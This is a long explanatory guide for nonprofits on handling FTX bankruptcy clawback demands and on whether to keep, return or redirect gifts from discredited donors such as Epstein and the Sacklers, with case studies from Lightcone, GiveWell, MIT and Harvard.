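A demand for repayment may come long after the funder's bankruptcy. FTX's charity arm gave CarbonPlan, a small climate research nonprofit, an unsolicited $200,000 in the summer of 2021. Freeman (2024), in *We're returning our unsolicited donation from FTX*, writes that the estate's lawyers emailed at the end of December 2023, when CarbonPlan had already spent much of the money on research. CarbonPlan agreed to repay after getting advice from its lawyers and board. Freeman called the loss painful but said it had little effect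 on the organization's plans.

Lightcone took longer to reply. Habryka spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers in 2023 and asked each how to respond to the estate's messages. They all advised waiting, because they doubted that the estate was ready to settle and expected it to use anything Lightcone said against Lightcone. The estate later complained in court that Lightcone had ignored its attempts to make contact.

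By May 2024 Habryka considered the advice not to respond "kind of a mistake". This is one person's view in hindsight, and an earlier reply might not have prevented the lawsuit. But the lawyers' reasons justified only withholding facts and offers, and an organization can do that and still reply. Without helping the estate's case, it can confirm that it has received the demand, explain that it is hiring a lawyer, and give a date for a full reply.

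The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had a more public dispute with FTX's bankruptcy estate over at least $6.5 million that FTX had sent it between May and September 2022. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), the estate told the court that the center had refused to account for the money voluntarily. The estate said that a phone call in August and emails in early October 2023 had not settled the matter, and that the center had not answered a formal request on October 10.

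On October 25, in the middle of Bankman-Fried's trial, the estate asked the court for a subpoena, an order to hand over documents or testify. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) covered the request the same day. The center may have had good legal reasons to refuse, but only the estate's version of the dispute became public. The outcome, including whether the center repaid anything, does not appear to have been reported.

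Morris James (2024), a Delaware law firm that offers to defend recipients sued by a funder's estate, warns that they typically have 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint. If they don't, the court can enter a default judgment against them without a hearing. The firm expected lawsuits to follow about 30 to 60 days after a demand letter, but the FTX estate contacted Lightcone in 2023 and didn't sue until May 13, 2024. The two sides agreed in June to give Lightcone more time, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

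The first defendant in that lawsuit was the Center for Applied Rationality, Lightcone's fiscal sponsor. Habryka says the estate had sent all its messages to the sponsor and made no distinction between the sponsor and its projects. The estate also sued a separate corporation, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., which according to Habryka had done nothing except receive a $50 deposit. A sponsor should agree with its projects in advance on who opens such messages, who hires the lawyer and who pays.

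### The deadline and tolling agreements

The estate could stop the clock on its November 11, 2024 deadline by filing a lawsuit or signing a tolling agreement, in which the recipient agrees to extend the deadline, but not by sending demand letters or negotiating.

A recipient should sign a tolling agreement only if it expects a lawsuit anyway. If the estate wants $3 million and has strong evidence, it will probably sue before the deadline, so the recipient loses little by signing and may avoid the cost and publicity of a court case. If the estate wants $40,000, it may well let the deadline pass, and signing would preserve a claim that would otherwise have expired.

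A careful agreement has a fixed end date, perhaps 90 days away, and bars the estate from suing before then. It should state that the recipient admits nothing and that the agreement does not revive claims that have already expired. The recipient's lawyer should put the new date in the calendar, because the estate will again be under pressure to sue then. Morris James reports that FTX's estate stepped up its lawsuits in early November 2024, just before the original deadline.

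Recipients who had not signed an agreement or been sued by the deadline were probably safe from a clawback in an American court. Recipients in other countries could be slightly less sure. One grantee in New Zealand planned to assume a clawback was still possible until that country's six-year limit had passed, but doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers to recover a small grant.

### What FTX's recipients repaid

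In 2024 a court-appointed examiner reported that the estate's lawyers had listed more than 1,200 charitable donations. They had pursued the largest first and concluded that recovering the smallest would cost more than it brought in. The estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing anyone. That total presumably included Effective Ventures' settlement, which would account for more than a third of it and leave an average of less than $900,000 from each of the other nonprofits.

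Effective Ventures' two charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX in 2022. For the American charity, this was about 89% of everything it had ever received from FTX. It had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, and the estate gave up its claim to that money. A commenter on *Habryka's quick takes* who had read the court papers thought the charity probably had no workable defense for the 2022 payments. Its defenses for the 2018 payments were much better, since those were more than four years old and Alameda might still have been solvent when it made them. The estate therefore lost little by dropping the older claims.

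Stanford University, where Bankman-Fried's parents taught, also said it would return its FTX donations, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on extinction risks, went through settlement proceedings to return FTX money and shared the outcome with other grantees who might face clawbacks.

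Organizations that had passed FTX money on to others often repaid less. GiveWell had received $1.5 million of it through the nonprofit New Venture Fund and sent it to charities in May 2022. The FTX estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, minus their legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000, which was $125,000 less than half the grant.

Silicon Valley Community Foundation got a different deal. In December 2021, two FTX executives had given it a large amount of FTT, the exchange's own token. It sold some of the tokens for $13.6 million and made $5 million in grants. According to CryptoSlate's *FTX eyes $21 million asset recovery through settlements with bank and charity*, the foundation agreed to return the remaining $8.57 million and the unsold tokens, minus its costs. The estate filed the agreement on October 30, 2024, twelve days before its deadline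 to sue, and the approaching deadline may have made the estate more willing to compromise.

Lightcone had spent almost all of its roughly $4 million in grants by the time FTX failed. It paid off its remaining commitments, ran out of money in early 2023, and stayed in debt until the third quarter of that year. Habryka later offered the estate about $700,000 out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. The estate rejected the offer without a counteroffer and sued for about $5 million, including the escrow deposit. Lightcone returned about half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees.

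| Recipient | FTX money | Amount repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures (both charities) | $26.8 million in 2022, about $2.7 million earlier | $26.8 million |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | Not publicly known |
| Stanford University | $5.5 million | All, as announced |
| ARC | $1.25 million | All, minus costs |
| CarbonPlan | $200,000 | All |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $13.6 million from token sales, plus unsold tokens | $8.57 million and the unsold tokens, minus costs |
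| GiveWell, as one of two intermediaries | $1.5 million | $625,000 |
| Lightcone | About $4 million | About half |

If Lightcone's "half" refers to the $4 million in grants, it repaid about $2 million and spent $600,000 on lawyers. The total is 65% of the grants, which is less than most of the others paid but nearly four times its first offer. Rejecting that offer therefore looks like a sensible decision by the estate for the creditors. Lightcone also did better than if it had repaid everything, although it didn't have the money to do so.

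These cases probably make the estate look tougher than it was with most recipients. Large gifts attract press coverage, large settlements appear in public court records, and organizations are more likely to write about a repayment they are proud of. In its request to approve the Effective Ventures settlement, the estate said that suing many of the smaller organizations the charity had funded would be uneconomical. People with grants of less than $50,000 still received demand letters, but letters cost almost nothing to send.

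### Whether to settle or fight

A board can compare a settlement offer with the average cost of going to court. If G is the gift, p the chance of losing and F the legal fees, that cost is:

average cost of fighting = p × G + F

Suppose an organization faces a demand to return a $1 million gift, with an 80% chance of losing if it fights and $150,000 in legal fees. Fighting would cost $800,000 + $150,000 = $950,000 on average, slightly less than repaying the whole gift. Fighting costs less on average than full repayment whenever the chance of losing is below 1 − F/G, where F is the fees and G is the gift. Here that threshold is 85%. Settling for $750,000 would save an average of $200,000 compared with fighting, minus the cost of negotiating.

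If the estate also expects to spend $150,000 on fees, it will net $650,000 on average by suing. Any settlement between $650,000 and $950,000 is therefore better for both sides than a trial. The table applies the same odds and fees to gifts of different sizes.

| Gift | Average cost to the charity of fighting | Average gain to the estate from suing |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $190,000 | −$110,000 |
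| $200,000 | $310,000 | $10,000 |
| $1 million | $950,000 | $650,000 |
| $5 million | $4.15 million | $3.85 million |

At $50,000, neither side can afford a trial, so the recipient can reasonably ignore a threat to sue, though not an actual lawsuit. This explains why the estate left the smallest gifts alone. At $200,000, CarbonPlan's amount, the estate has little to gain from suing, but the charity would lose more by fighting than by repaying in full. In theory, such a charity could bargain hard and hope that the estate would not go to court, but CarbonPlan chose to repay rather than take that risk.

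The result depends heavily on two guesses, the chance of losing and the legal fees. Each ten percentage points in the chance of losing changes the expected cost of fighting a $1 million claim by $100,000, so a lawyer's estimate of 70% to 90% gives a range of $850,000 to $1.05 million. Fees are easy to underestimate. Lightcone spent about 15% of its grants on lawyers, the same proportion as in the $1 million example, even though it settled. Fees do not fall in proportion to the size of the claim, because a lawyer has to read the same court papers in a small case.

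If the funder made several payments, the board should estimate its chances of keeping each one, because a single estimate for the whole sum would hide the differences between them. Effective Ventures' American charity would have gained little by fighting over its 2022 money, but its stronger position on the older payments was worth up to $2.7 million in the negotiations.

The average also understates how bad losing would be. In the $1 million example, the charity has a 20% chance of paying $150,000 and an 80% chance of paying $1.15 million, for an average of $950,000. A charity with $1 million in free reserves could afford the average but would probably have to close if it lost, so it should be willing to pay somewhat more than $950,000 to avoid a trial if it can keep operating afterward.

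A charity that is short of money may be able to negotiate more strongly with the estate. If it has only $300,000 and spends half on lawyers, the estate can win at most the other $150,000. With an 80% chance of winning and $150,000 in fees of its own, the estate would lose $30,000 on average by suing, so it should prefer an immediate payment of $200,000. The charity will have to show the estate full accounts to prove how little it has.

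Estates have made such allowances before. Commenters on Molly's announcement looked up what happened after the collapse of Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, the largest known. The trustee dropped or never brought 533 claims because repayment would have caused hardship. He also settled with Hadassah, a charity that runs a hospital, for about 58% of what he could have claimed, to keep the hospital open. In general, however, he aimed to recover 95% from recipients who had acted in good faith.

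Lightcone offered most of what it had, and the estate still refused. One commenter said Lightcone's poverty might not have mattered because the estate was also suing Lightcone's fiscal sponsor and a related company, so a joint settlement would have to reflect what all of them could pay. The estate may also have expected Lightcone to raise more money later, which it did. Pleading poverty works best for an organization that has no fiscal sponsor, owns no property and is unlikely to raise much more money.

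The formula leaves out staff time, which can be the largest cost for a small organization. Habryka spent most of his energy for a year on the legal defense. If a director's attention is worth $300,000 a year to the organization, six months spent on a lawsuit adds $150,000 to the cost, as much as the legal fees in the example.

The calculation also leaves out reputation. An organization that fights customers who lost their savings may alienate future donors and staff, and the estate's lawyers can quote the organization's emails in public filings. Repaying can also upset donors if they learn that money they gave for research went to someone else's creditors. A board that already believes it should return the money for moral reasons may not need the calculation, but can still use it to decide whether to ask for a deduction for costs.

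### Getting a release

The last step is to get a release, the estate's signed promise not to pursue further claims over the same money. A recipient should not pay without one. If a grantee returns $500,000 to the foundation that made the grant, and Alameda's managers later show that the money came from Alameda, the grantee could face a demand for another $500,000. Molly warned grantees about this kind of double claim in 2022 and called proper release paperwork "crucial".

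The release should name every bankrupt company in the group, not just the one that paid, and cover every payment the recipient has listed, including any the estate has agreed not to pursue. It should also protect the recipient's staff, fiscal sponsor and grantees. GiveWell's settlement protected the charities GiveWell had funded from claims over their share of the money. If the recipient pays in installments, the agreement should state what happens when one is late, since the estate may want to revive its full claim.

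An organization released from repaying a collapsed funder's estate may still have to answer the estate's requests for information. Effective Ventures' American charity negotiated relief from those requests too, but the estate kept its right to demand documents from the British charity. A group with several legal entities should check whether each one is free of both repayment claims and information requests.

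The organization must also decide which funds to use to pay the bankruptcy estate. Donors who gave money for a particular project have not agreed to let it be used this way. GiveWell paid from unrestricted funds.

Large settlements need the court's approval, which the estate usually requests, so the agreement should take effect only when the judge approves it. The hearing on Silicon Valley Community Foundation's settlement was three weeks after the estate filed the deal. The filing is public, so the director should tell staff and major donors about the settlement before they read about it in the news. GiveWell prepared answers for journalists, but none had asked by the time it wrote its account of the settlement.

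## Keeping, returning or redirecting money from a discredited donor

Sometimes no court will make a charity give up a discredited donor's money. The deadline for a clawback may have passed, or the donor may be disgraced but still solvent. The board then has to decide whether to keep the money, return it, or redirect it by giving a similar amount to another recipient, usually a group that helps victims.

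The right choice depends largely on how the donor's wrongdoing relates to the money. The donor may have stolen it, as FTX did from its customers. It may have come from a business that harmed people. The Sackler family, for example, made its fortune from Purdue Pharma, whose marketing of the painkiller OxyContin helped fuel the opioid crisis. Or the donor may have committed a serious wrong unrelated to how they earned the money. Many people put the financier Jeffrey Epstein in this group. He pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution and procuring a minor for it, and continued to fund scientists after his release. He was arrested on federal sex trafficking charges in July 2019.

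A board can get this classification wrong. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, an account of taking Epstein's money, the AI researcher Goertzel now thinks blackmail and theft were probably central to how Epstein made it. If so, at least some of Epstein's gifts were more like FTX's than the recipients assumed.

### What recipients owe to victims

The duty to return a donor's money is clearest when the money was stolen, because its owners never agreed to give it up. ARC wrote that its FTX grant "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors". This argument applies even if the recipient accepted the money in good faith.

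The duty to return the money is weaker if the victims recover their losses elsewhere, and ARC said it might reconsider if FTX's customers did. FTX's estate later promised most customers more than their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy. But bitcoin's price had risen several-fold since then, so customers who had held it still missed most of the gain.

It is harder to say what recipients owe once they have spent the money. Yudkowsky (2022), in *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money*, compared FTX's grantees to its electricity supplier. Nobody expects the supplier to refund FTX's payments, and he argued that a researcher who has done the work has likewise earned the pay. Someone who can no longer do the work might return part of the grant, but could keep enough to cover a month of looking for another job. Yudkowsky also pointed to Miami, which had sold FTX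 the naming rights to a sports arena for $135 million and was unlikely to give all of it back. He suspected that people press charity workers harder than stadium owners because charity workers take the criticism seriously.

The comparison with FTX's electricity supplier works well for individuals, because a researcher who spent six months on an FTX project gave up the chance to do other paid work. It works less well for charities. The supplier gave FTX something it would have had to buy anyway, while research published for everyone gave FTX's customers no particular benefit. A charity that exists to do research is also no worse off for having done some with stolen money, though it may still be unable to repay without using later donations. ARC acknowledged that the question was more complex for organizations that had spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have done.

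One workable standard is for a charity to return the amount by which the grant still leaves it better off. Suppose it received $1 million of stolen money. It spent $500,000 on a project it would not otherwise have started and $200,000 on salaries it would have paid anyway, and it has $300,000 left. By covering those salaries, the grant freed $200,000 of the charity's own money, so the charity should return that amount plus the remaining $300,000, or $500,000 in total. Its finances would then be where they would have been without the grant, and it would not have to cover the project's cost itself.

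Yudkowsky accepted one argument for giving up more. FTX's founder claimed to be making money to do good, and if the good works survive, the next person tempted to steal for a good cause may conclude that stealing works. Yudkowsky called this "completely valid" but thought that anyone who would suffer real hardship should leave it to others, such as a future billionaire who could repay the whole sum with interest. The argument is strongest for unspent money, because repaying a grant cannot undo finished research. If the estate no longer accepts returns, the argument also favors giving leftover money to a cause FTX's leaders never funded, because spending it on AI safety would give them some of what they wanted.

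Victims of a harmful business have a weaker claim to any particular gift, since the donor's customers paid for a product and only some of the profit came from wrongdoing. The date of the gift also matters. Arthur Sackler, a brother of two of Purdue's owners, died in 1987, nine years before OxyContin went on sale, so a museum has good reason to treat his gifts differently from later ones. If the wrong had nothing to do with the money, the victims have a claim against the donor but not against the laboratory that received the money, though the laboratory may still choose to help them.

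### The good the money can still do

An organization can't justify keeping stolen money by pointing to the useful things it could pay for, which is the usual reason for keeping tainted money. The thief could have justified the theft the same way, and the customers whose savings were stolen were entitled to decide what good the money should do.

The argument is much stronger when the alternative is to return the money to the wrongdoer. If a university had returned a gift to Epstein in 2015, he would have been richer and none of his victims would have gained. Michigan Public's *Philanthropy in science has little oversight. Jeffrey Epstein exploited that* (2026) quotes several critics of how science accepts donations, but it also includes a case for sometimes accepting money from discredited donors. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies philanthropy, acknowledged that no money is untainted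 and that someone who had served a prison sentence might offer a gift as atonement. His condition was that universities discuss such gifts in public.

AI safety groups face a version of this choice with money tied to AI companies. Some researchers in the field believe that building more capable AI is itself dangerous, so they see a grant from the OpenAI Foundation or an Anthropic founder as money from a harmful business. Refusing the grant would leave the money with the people they believe are causing the harm, but accepting it may let the company present the grant as evidence that its critics approve of the company.

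### Complicity and the donor's reputation

A charity that accepted money without knowing about the donor's crime did not knowingly help a criminal. But if it accepts another installment or keeps praising the donor after learning the facts, it is helping someone it knows to be dangerous or dishonest.

Epstein's case shows how recipients can help a donor's reputation. Goertzel says he was reassured in 2008 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the linguist Noam Chomsky still accepted Epstein, whose ties to Harvard, Stanford and MIT made him seem "odd but legit". Goertzel calls this "status by association", which means that each recipient, even one that gave Epstein no publicity, made it easier for the next to accept his money. Goertzel has an interest in describing himself as one of many people whom Epstein deceived, but MIT's president at the time, Rafael Reif, made a similar admission. In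 an August 2019 letter, he expressed "shame and distress" that MIT had helped to raise Epstein's reputation, according to Physics World's *MIT Media Lab boss quits over Jeffrey Epstein links*.

Donors can also harm other people more directly, because they often get access. Two former attendees of Interlochen Center for the Arts, a Michigan school and summer camp that Epstein supported, reported sexual conduct by him, according to *Investigation revealed 'devastating' reports of sexual misconduct at school supported by Epstein* (White, 2026).

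These are strong reasons to refuse new gifts, remove the donor's name and end the visits, but weaker reasons to return old money. Once everyone knows what the donor did, the gift no longer improves the donor's reputation much, and returning it cannot undo the benefit the donor already received.

### Lessig's case for anonymity, and MIT's experience

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, argued in 2019 that if a university takes money from criminals or from people who got rich through wrongdoing, it should keep the gift anonymous so that the donor cannot use it to look respectable. He was writing about his friend Joi Ito, who had resigned as director of the MIT Media Lab over Epstein's donations. Techdirt's *Dear Larry Lessig* quotes his term "Type 3" for criminals "whose wealth does not derive from their crime", while "Type 4" covered people whose wealth itself came from wrongdoing. Lessig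 considered the secrecy around Epstein's gifts the one thing that MIT had done right, though many readers considered it the worst part of the scandal.

Lessig thought MIT should not have taken the money. According to *Ethics of Technology*, a handout for a university class, his reason was the "great risk of great harm" if people discovered the gift. Secrecy is an odd remedy for that risk, because it keeps the donor from gaining a better reputation but makes discovery more painful for the students and staff who learn that their institution hid the gift from them.

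MIT had tried almost exactly what Lessig recommended. In 2013 three of its vice presidents learned of Epstein's gifts to the Media Lab and of his conviction. MIT had no policy on controversial donors, so they made up a rule. It would accept his donations if they stayed small and unpublicized, so that he could not use them to repair his reputation or gain influence. The law firm Goodwin Procter later investigated, and MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein* summarizes what it found:

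- Between 2002 and 2017, Epstein made ten gifts worth $850,000. Nine of them, worth $750,000, came after his conviction.
- The Media Lab received $525,000 of this and Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering, $225,000.
- In 2012 Lloyd deliberately let midlevel staff process two gifts of $50,000 without telling them about Epstein's record. Epstein meant these gifts as a test of whether MIT would take his money.
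- Lloyd had also put a personal gift of $60,000 from Epstein into his own bank account years earlier and had not reported it.
- Epstein visited MIT nine times between 2013 and 2017 without the senior leadership's knowledge.

Epstein repeatedly broke the rule against publicity. In 2014 he claimed credit for two gifts to MIT that he had not made. Keeping gifts small did little to prevent publicity. According to Goertzel, Epstein gave $25,000 to an AI laboratory in Ethiopia largely because he wanted to issue a press release about it.

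Someone who agrees with Lessig could reply that MIT never made the gifts properly anonymous, since it sent Epstein a thank-you letter signed by the president and the Media Lab welcomed him to campus. A stricter rule would forbid letters and visits, but it would still depend on the donor's silence, which a university has little reason to expect from someone it distrusts enough to hide the gift. Secrecy also excludes people who might object. Several MIT employees did know about Epstein and tried to warn their superiors, without success. Reich would instead require private universities to disclose every donor, the amount and any conditions. Disclosure is the better test for a convicted donor, and a board should refuse such a donor's gift if it would not accept it publicly.

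Goodwin Procter found that the vice presidents had acted in good faith and broken no policy, since none existed, but had made "collective and significant errors in judgment". They had not properly considered MIT's values, the effect on its community if the donations became known, or whether MIT itself should have insisted on anonymity. MIT put Lloyd on paid leave, though he kept his tenured post. It promised $850,000 to charities for survivors of sexual abuse, set up two committees to write rules on gifts and outside relationships, and had three senior officials review significant gifts in the meantime. Reif also ordered better protection for whistleblowers.

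### Harvard's ban and the ways around it

Harvard made a better decision than MIT but did not enforce it well. Before his conviction, Epstein gave Harvard $9,179,000, including $6.5 million to start the Program for Evolutionary Dynamics, run by the mathematician and biologist Martin Nowak. He donated $736,000 after his arrest in 2006, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard concludes Epstein review*. In 2008 Harvard's president, Drew Faust, decided to take nothing more from him. Several professors asked the university to reconsider in 2013, but a dean, Michael Smith, refused because he thought accepting the money would be inconsistent with Harvard's efforts against sexual assault on campus.

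Epstein then introduced two Harvard scientists to other donors, who gave them money, according to Bacow's *Report Regarding Jeffrey Epstein's Connections to Harvard* (2020). Axios' *"The Leon Black route" at Harvard* (2020) describes how he introduced Nowak to the investor Leon Black when the program needed more money. Both donors told Harvard that they had decided independently and used their own funds, and the review found nothing to contradict them. But Harvard's fundraisers knew about the introductions and did nothing to discourage them, and no policy required them to.

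Epstein also kept his access to the program, visiting its offices more than 40 times between 2010 and 2018, mostly to talk to prominent academics. At his request, the program gave him a page on its website, part of an effort to repair his image. According to Harvard Magazine's *Jeffrey Epstein's Harvard ties detailed in official report* (2020), the page stayed up until advocates for survivors of sexual assault complained in October 2014.

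Harvard's lawyers recommended that the university formally tell fundraisers and affected faculty when it bans a donor, and say whether the ban is permanent. They also recommended sending more gifts through the university's Gift Policy Committee. A small nonprofit can announce a ban in a one-page notice that covers money, introductions to other donors, visits and use of the website.

Harvard gave its unspent $200,937 from Epstein to two groups that help victims of trafficking and sexual assault. That was about 2% of what he had donated to Harvard, whereas MIT promised an amount equal to everything he had given it. The difference has some justification, because Harvard had spent most of his money before anyone there knew of his crimes, while MIT had accepted most of his donations after learning of them.

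### What the Epstein files added

A House of Representatives committee released a batch of Epstein's emails in November 2025, and the Justice Department released about three million pages on January 30, 2026. The new information about AI research concerns modest sums. Goertzel, who works on artificial general intelligence, used the emails to reconstruct about $360,000 in funding from Epstein. Goertzel writes that about $100,000 of this came after the 2008 sentence, but the payments listed in the same post suggest that $100,000 came in 2001 and about $260,000 from 2009 onward.

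About $100,000 of the later money served as the private matching funds that Hong Kong's government required for research grants. A small donation can therefore matter more to a recipient than its size suggests, which is another weakness in MIT's rule.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found his name in the Epstein files 26 times. In 2010, when he was at MIT, an intermediary asked about funding a project on cryptography and nature. Aaronson told NPR that he had never heard of Epstein and forwarded the message to his mother. She warned him about "getting sucked into this slime machine", and he turned the money down.

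The files also give more reason to doubt that Epstein would accept anonymity. In 2014, the year after MIT adopted its rule, he set up a trust that named the university as a possible final beneficiary. The money was to create "The Jeffrey E. Epstein Fund" for student aid, according to The Tech's *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026).

Some of Epstein's money came under another name. In 2017, the University of Arizona's fundraising foundation took a gift from Gratitude America Ltd. The Daily Wildcat, the university's student newspaper, reported that the university said the foundation's leaders had not known of Epstein's involvement at the time, although some employees had.

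Harvard reopened its Epstein investigation in November 2025 and extended it to donors in February 2026, as Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Epstein Probe Widened* reported. Raskin (2026), a Democratic congressman, told Harvard's president in a letter that the 2020 review had missed a series of donations Epstein made after the ban. Harvard had publicly concluded that it accepted none after his conviction. The Hasty Pudding Institute, a theatrical and social organization linked to Harvard, received at least $375,000 from Epstein between 2013 and 2019, so part of the disagreement may be about which organizations count as Harvard. The university had announced no results from the new review by June 2026.

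### The Sackler name

Museums and universities mostly kept the Sacklers' past gifts and stopped taking new ones. In 2019 the British art museum group Tate and the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York said they would accept no more money from Sacklers connected with Purdue. Both left the family's name on their walls at first but later took it down. Tufts University removed the name from its medical school in 2019, kept the donations, and created a $3 million fund for work on addiction. Oxford removed the name from its buildings in 2023 and kept the money for its original purposes.

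This combination is reasonable. Much of the money had gone into buildings years earlier, and a refund would have gone to the family, not to people with addictions. But the name continued to honor the Sacklers. Tufts also came closer than the others to helping the people the business had harmed.

Some donors withdrew on their own. The Dr Mortimer and Theresa Sackler Foundation stopped all its giving in the UK, according to *Refusing or returning donations* by the law firm Withers. The firm's *Major gifts and new Charity Commission guidance* reports that many of Withers' charity clients now hesitate to grant naming rights without a time limit or a right to remove the name. Without either, a charity may need the donor's consent or a court's permission to remove the name.

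### ProPublica and Stanford

Two well-known recipients of FTX money outside AI safety promised to return all they had received. A foundation run by Sam Bankman-Fried and his brother had given ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, $1.6 million of a planned $5 million for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. ProPublica (2022) announced five weeks after FTX's bankruptcy that it would return the money and pay for the work from other sources. It waited until it was clear who should receive the funds, and reached an agreement with FTX's estate in November 2023.

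Stanford had already been talking to the FTX estate's lawyers when it promised in September 2023 to return the gifts in full, according to *Stanford University will return 'entirety' of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million* (Pollard and Randles, 2023). The estate had just sued Bankman-Fried's parents, alleging that Stanford received the gifts between November 2021 and May 2022.

| Recipient | Donor | Received | Given up |
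|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Epstein | $850,000 | $850,000 promised to charities for survivors |
| Harvard | Epstein | $9.18 million | $200,937 to two charities for victims |
| ProPublica | Bankman-Fried family foundation | $1.6 million | All, to FTX's estate |
| Stanford | FTX companies and foundation | $5.5 million, as the estate alleged | All, as promised, to FTX's estate |

ProPublica and Stanford called their decisions voluntary or made them without a court order, but the estate could probably have sued both, because their gifts were recent enough for a clawback claim. Both also had other money. Their decisions therefore show prompt cooperation more than sacrifice. A two-person research group that has already spent its grant can't be expected to do the same.

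### How much reputational harm to expect

Boards often return money because they fear losing other donors. A simple calculation shows how large that loss would have to be. If K is the tainted money the charity still has, D its yearly donations from everyone else, and T the number of years the scandal lasts, then keeping the money costs more than it brings in when other donations fall by more than:

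K ÷ (D × T)

A charity that holds $500,000 from a discredited donor and receives $2 million a year from others would lose money overall by keeping it if doing so reduced those other donations by more than 25% for one year, or by more than about 8% a year for three years. It can call its ten largest donors to find out whether a drop that large is likely. It should not use this calculation to decide whether to return stolen money, because the victims' claim doesn't depend on what other donors think.

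What happened to effective altruism after FTX does not show how large such losses usually are. Coefficient Giving's money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, so the scandal did not stop other people from giving to a group with close ties to the movement. But the AI boom was making new donors rich at the same time, and they might have given more without the scandal.

The staff and management time lost is easier to see. MIT's review of Epstein's donations took four months and involved 73 interviews and more than 610,000 emails and documents, and the Media Lab lost its director. A legal bill as large as the one Effective Ventures paid for its FTX investigation and related work would have used up most of what Epstein gave MIT.

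### A procedure for the board

The board should decide without anyone who solicited or approved the gift or has personal ties to the donor. MIT's president and executive vice president withdrew from overseeing its investigation. The chair of its governing board did the same when investigators found that he had discussed Epstein with Ito, according to MIT News' *Jeffrey Epstein and MIT* (2020). The board also hired a second law firm, which had never worked for MIT. A small charity cannot afford two law firms, but it can ask a trustee from another organization to review the facts.

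The board can then work through the decision in this order:

1. Refuse new payments, move unspent money to a separate account, and stop using the donor's name.
2. Ask a lawyer whether anyone has a legal claim to the money and whether the charity has the power to give it away. If there is a bankruptcy estate, any return should come with a release.
3. Establish what the donor did, where the money came from, and what people at the charity knew when they accepted it.
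4. Use the table below as a starting point, and write down any reason for departing from it.
5. Calculate the amount, and check that the charity can pay it without breaking promises to staff or to other donors.

| Source of the money | Unspent money | Money already spent | New gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | Return to the victims, usually through the estate | Return what the grant saved the charity | Refuse |
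| A harmful business | Keep, or use it to repair the harm | Keep | Refuse while the harm continues |
| A serious wrong unrelated to the money | Redirect, or keep if nobody at the charity knew | Keep, or match it if the charity knew | Refuse unless the board would announce the gift |

Redirecting money can cause legal trouble for a small charity. A group set up to research AI safety may not be allowed to give its funds to a charity for sexual assault survivors. It can instead ask another of its donors to make that gift, or spend the money on work within its purposes that would not benefit the disgraced donor.

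In England and Wales, the Charity Commission expects trustees to weigh the harms of returning a gift as they would the harms of refusing one. Trustees should set aside their personal motives and be able to show that they considered the relevant factors, according to Civil Society's *'Your starting point is to accept donations,' Commission tells charities* (2024). Many returns don't need the Commission's consent, as Browne Jacobson's *Donations to charities* (2024) explains, but some do.

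The charity should publish the amount and date of each gift, who approved it, what they knew about the donor, how much of the money is left, and where it will go. It can leave out the names of junior staff, as MIT did. It should mark its first figures as provisional, since MIT's rose from about $800,000 to $850,000 after a proper investigation. If the charity can't pay at once, it should give a date for its next update. These statements can be short. ARC's 2022 announcement was three short paragraphs, and its 2024 update was one sentence.

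## How a dominant funder limits what a nonprofit can do and say

Donors worry about being linked to embarrassing charities, just as charities worry about being linked to disgraced donors. A solvent, respected donor who stops giving for this reason can do as much damage as one who goes bankrupt, although no one asks the charity to return past grants. Donors can also rule out topics or attach conditions, and some grantees censor themselves without being asked.

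### Good Ventures' withdrawal

In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas and, by default, enter no new ones in the near term. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, and it expected to keep increasing its total giving.

After the announcement, it stopped accepting grant recommendations from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in the areas it had left. A program officer could still think a project in one of those areas was excellent, but had lost the main source of money for it.

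In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock paraphrases the foundation's public explanation as being overstretched and needing to cut back a bit, and calls this "classic PR speak". But in a fundraising appeal that Pollock quotes, Lightcone, the group behind LessWrong, wrote that Open Philanthropy seemed to be avoiding anything with "unacceptable reputational costs for Dustin Moskovitz". According to Lightcone, Good Ventures would no longer fund "rationality community building", meaning support for the community around LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning. An early version of the appeal said that almost any amount of such work disqualified a group from funding. Lightcone later softened the sentence and admitted that it found the exact lines confusing.

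Lightcone had just lost a major funder and was describing that funder's motives from outside. But its explanation would explain why it lost the funding even though most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff, as far as Lightcone knew, still thought LessWrong was very much worth funding. Pollock guesses that the FTX scandal caused the change. The two explanations are compatible, because defending a controversial grant takes time, and an overstretched donor has good reason to drop the grants that attract the most criticism.

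Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise. Its staff also said they advised more than 20 other donors and had directed tens of millions of dollars from those donors in a year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

Another dispute concerned whether Good Ventures would fund right-of-center policy work. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum thread by an Open Philanthropy staff member, accepted that the foundation could decline, since donors may follow their own values, but argued that a funder this important has to be open about what it excludes. Someone who knew that the largest funder would never support their field might take a well-paid job and donate to the field instead of working in it.

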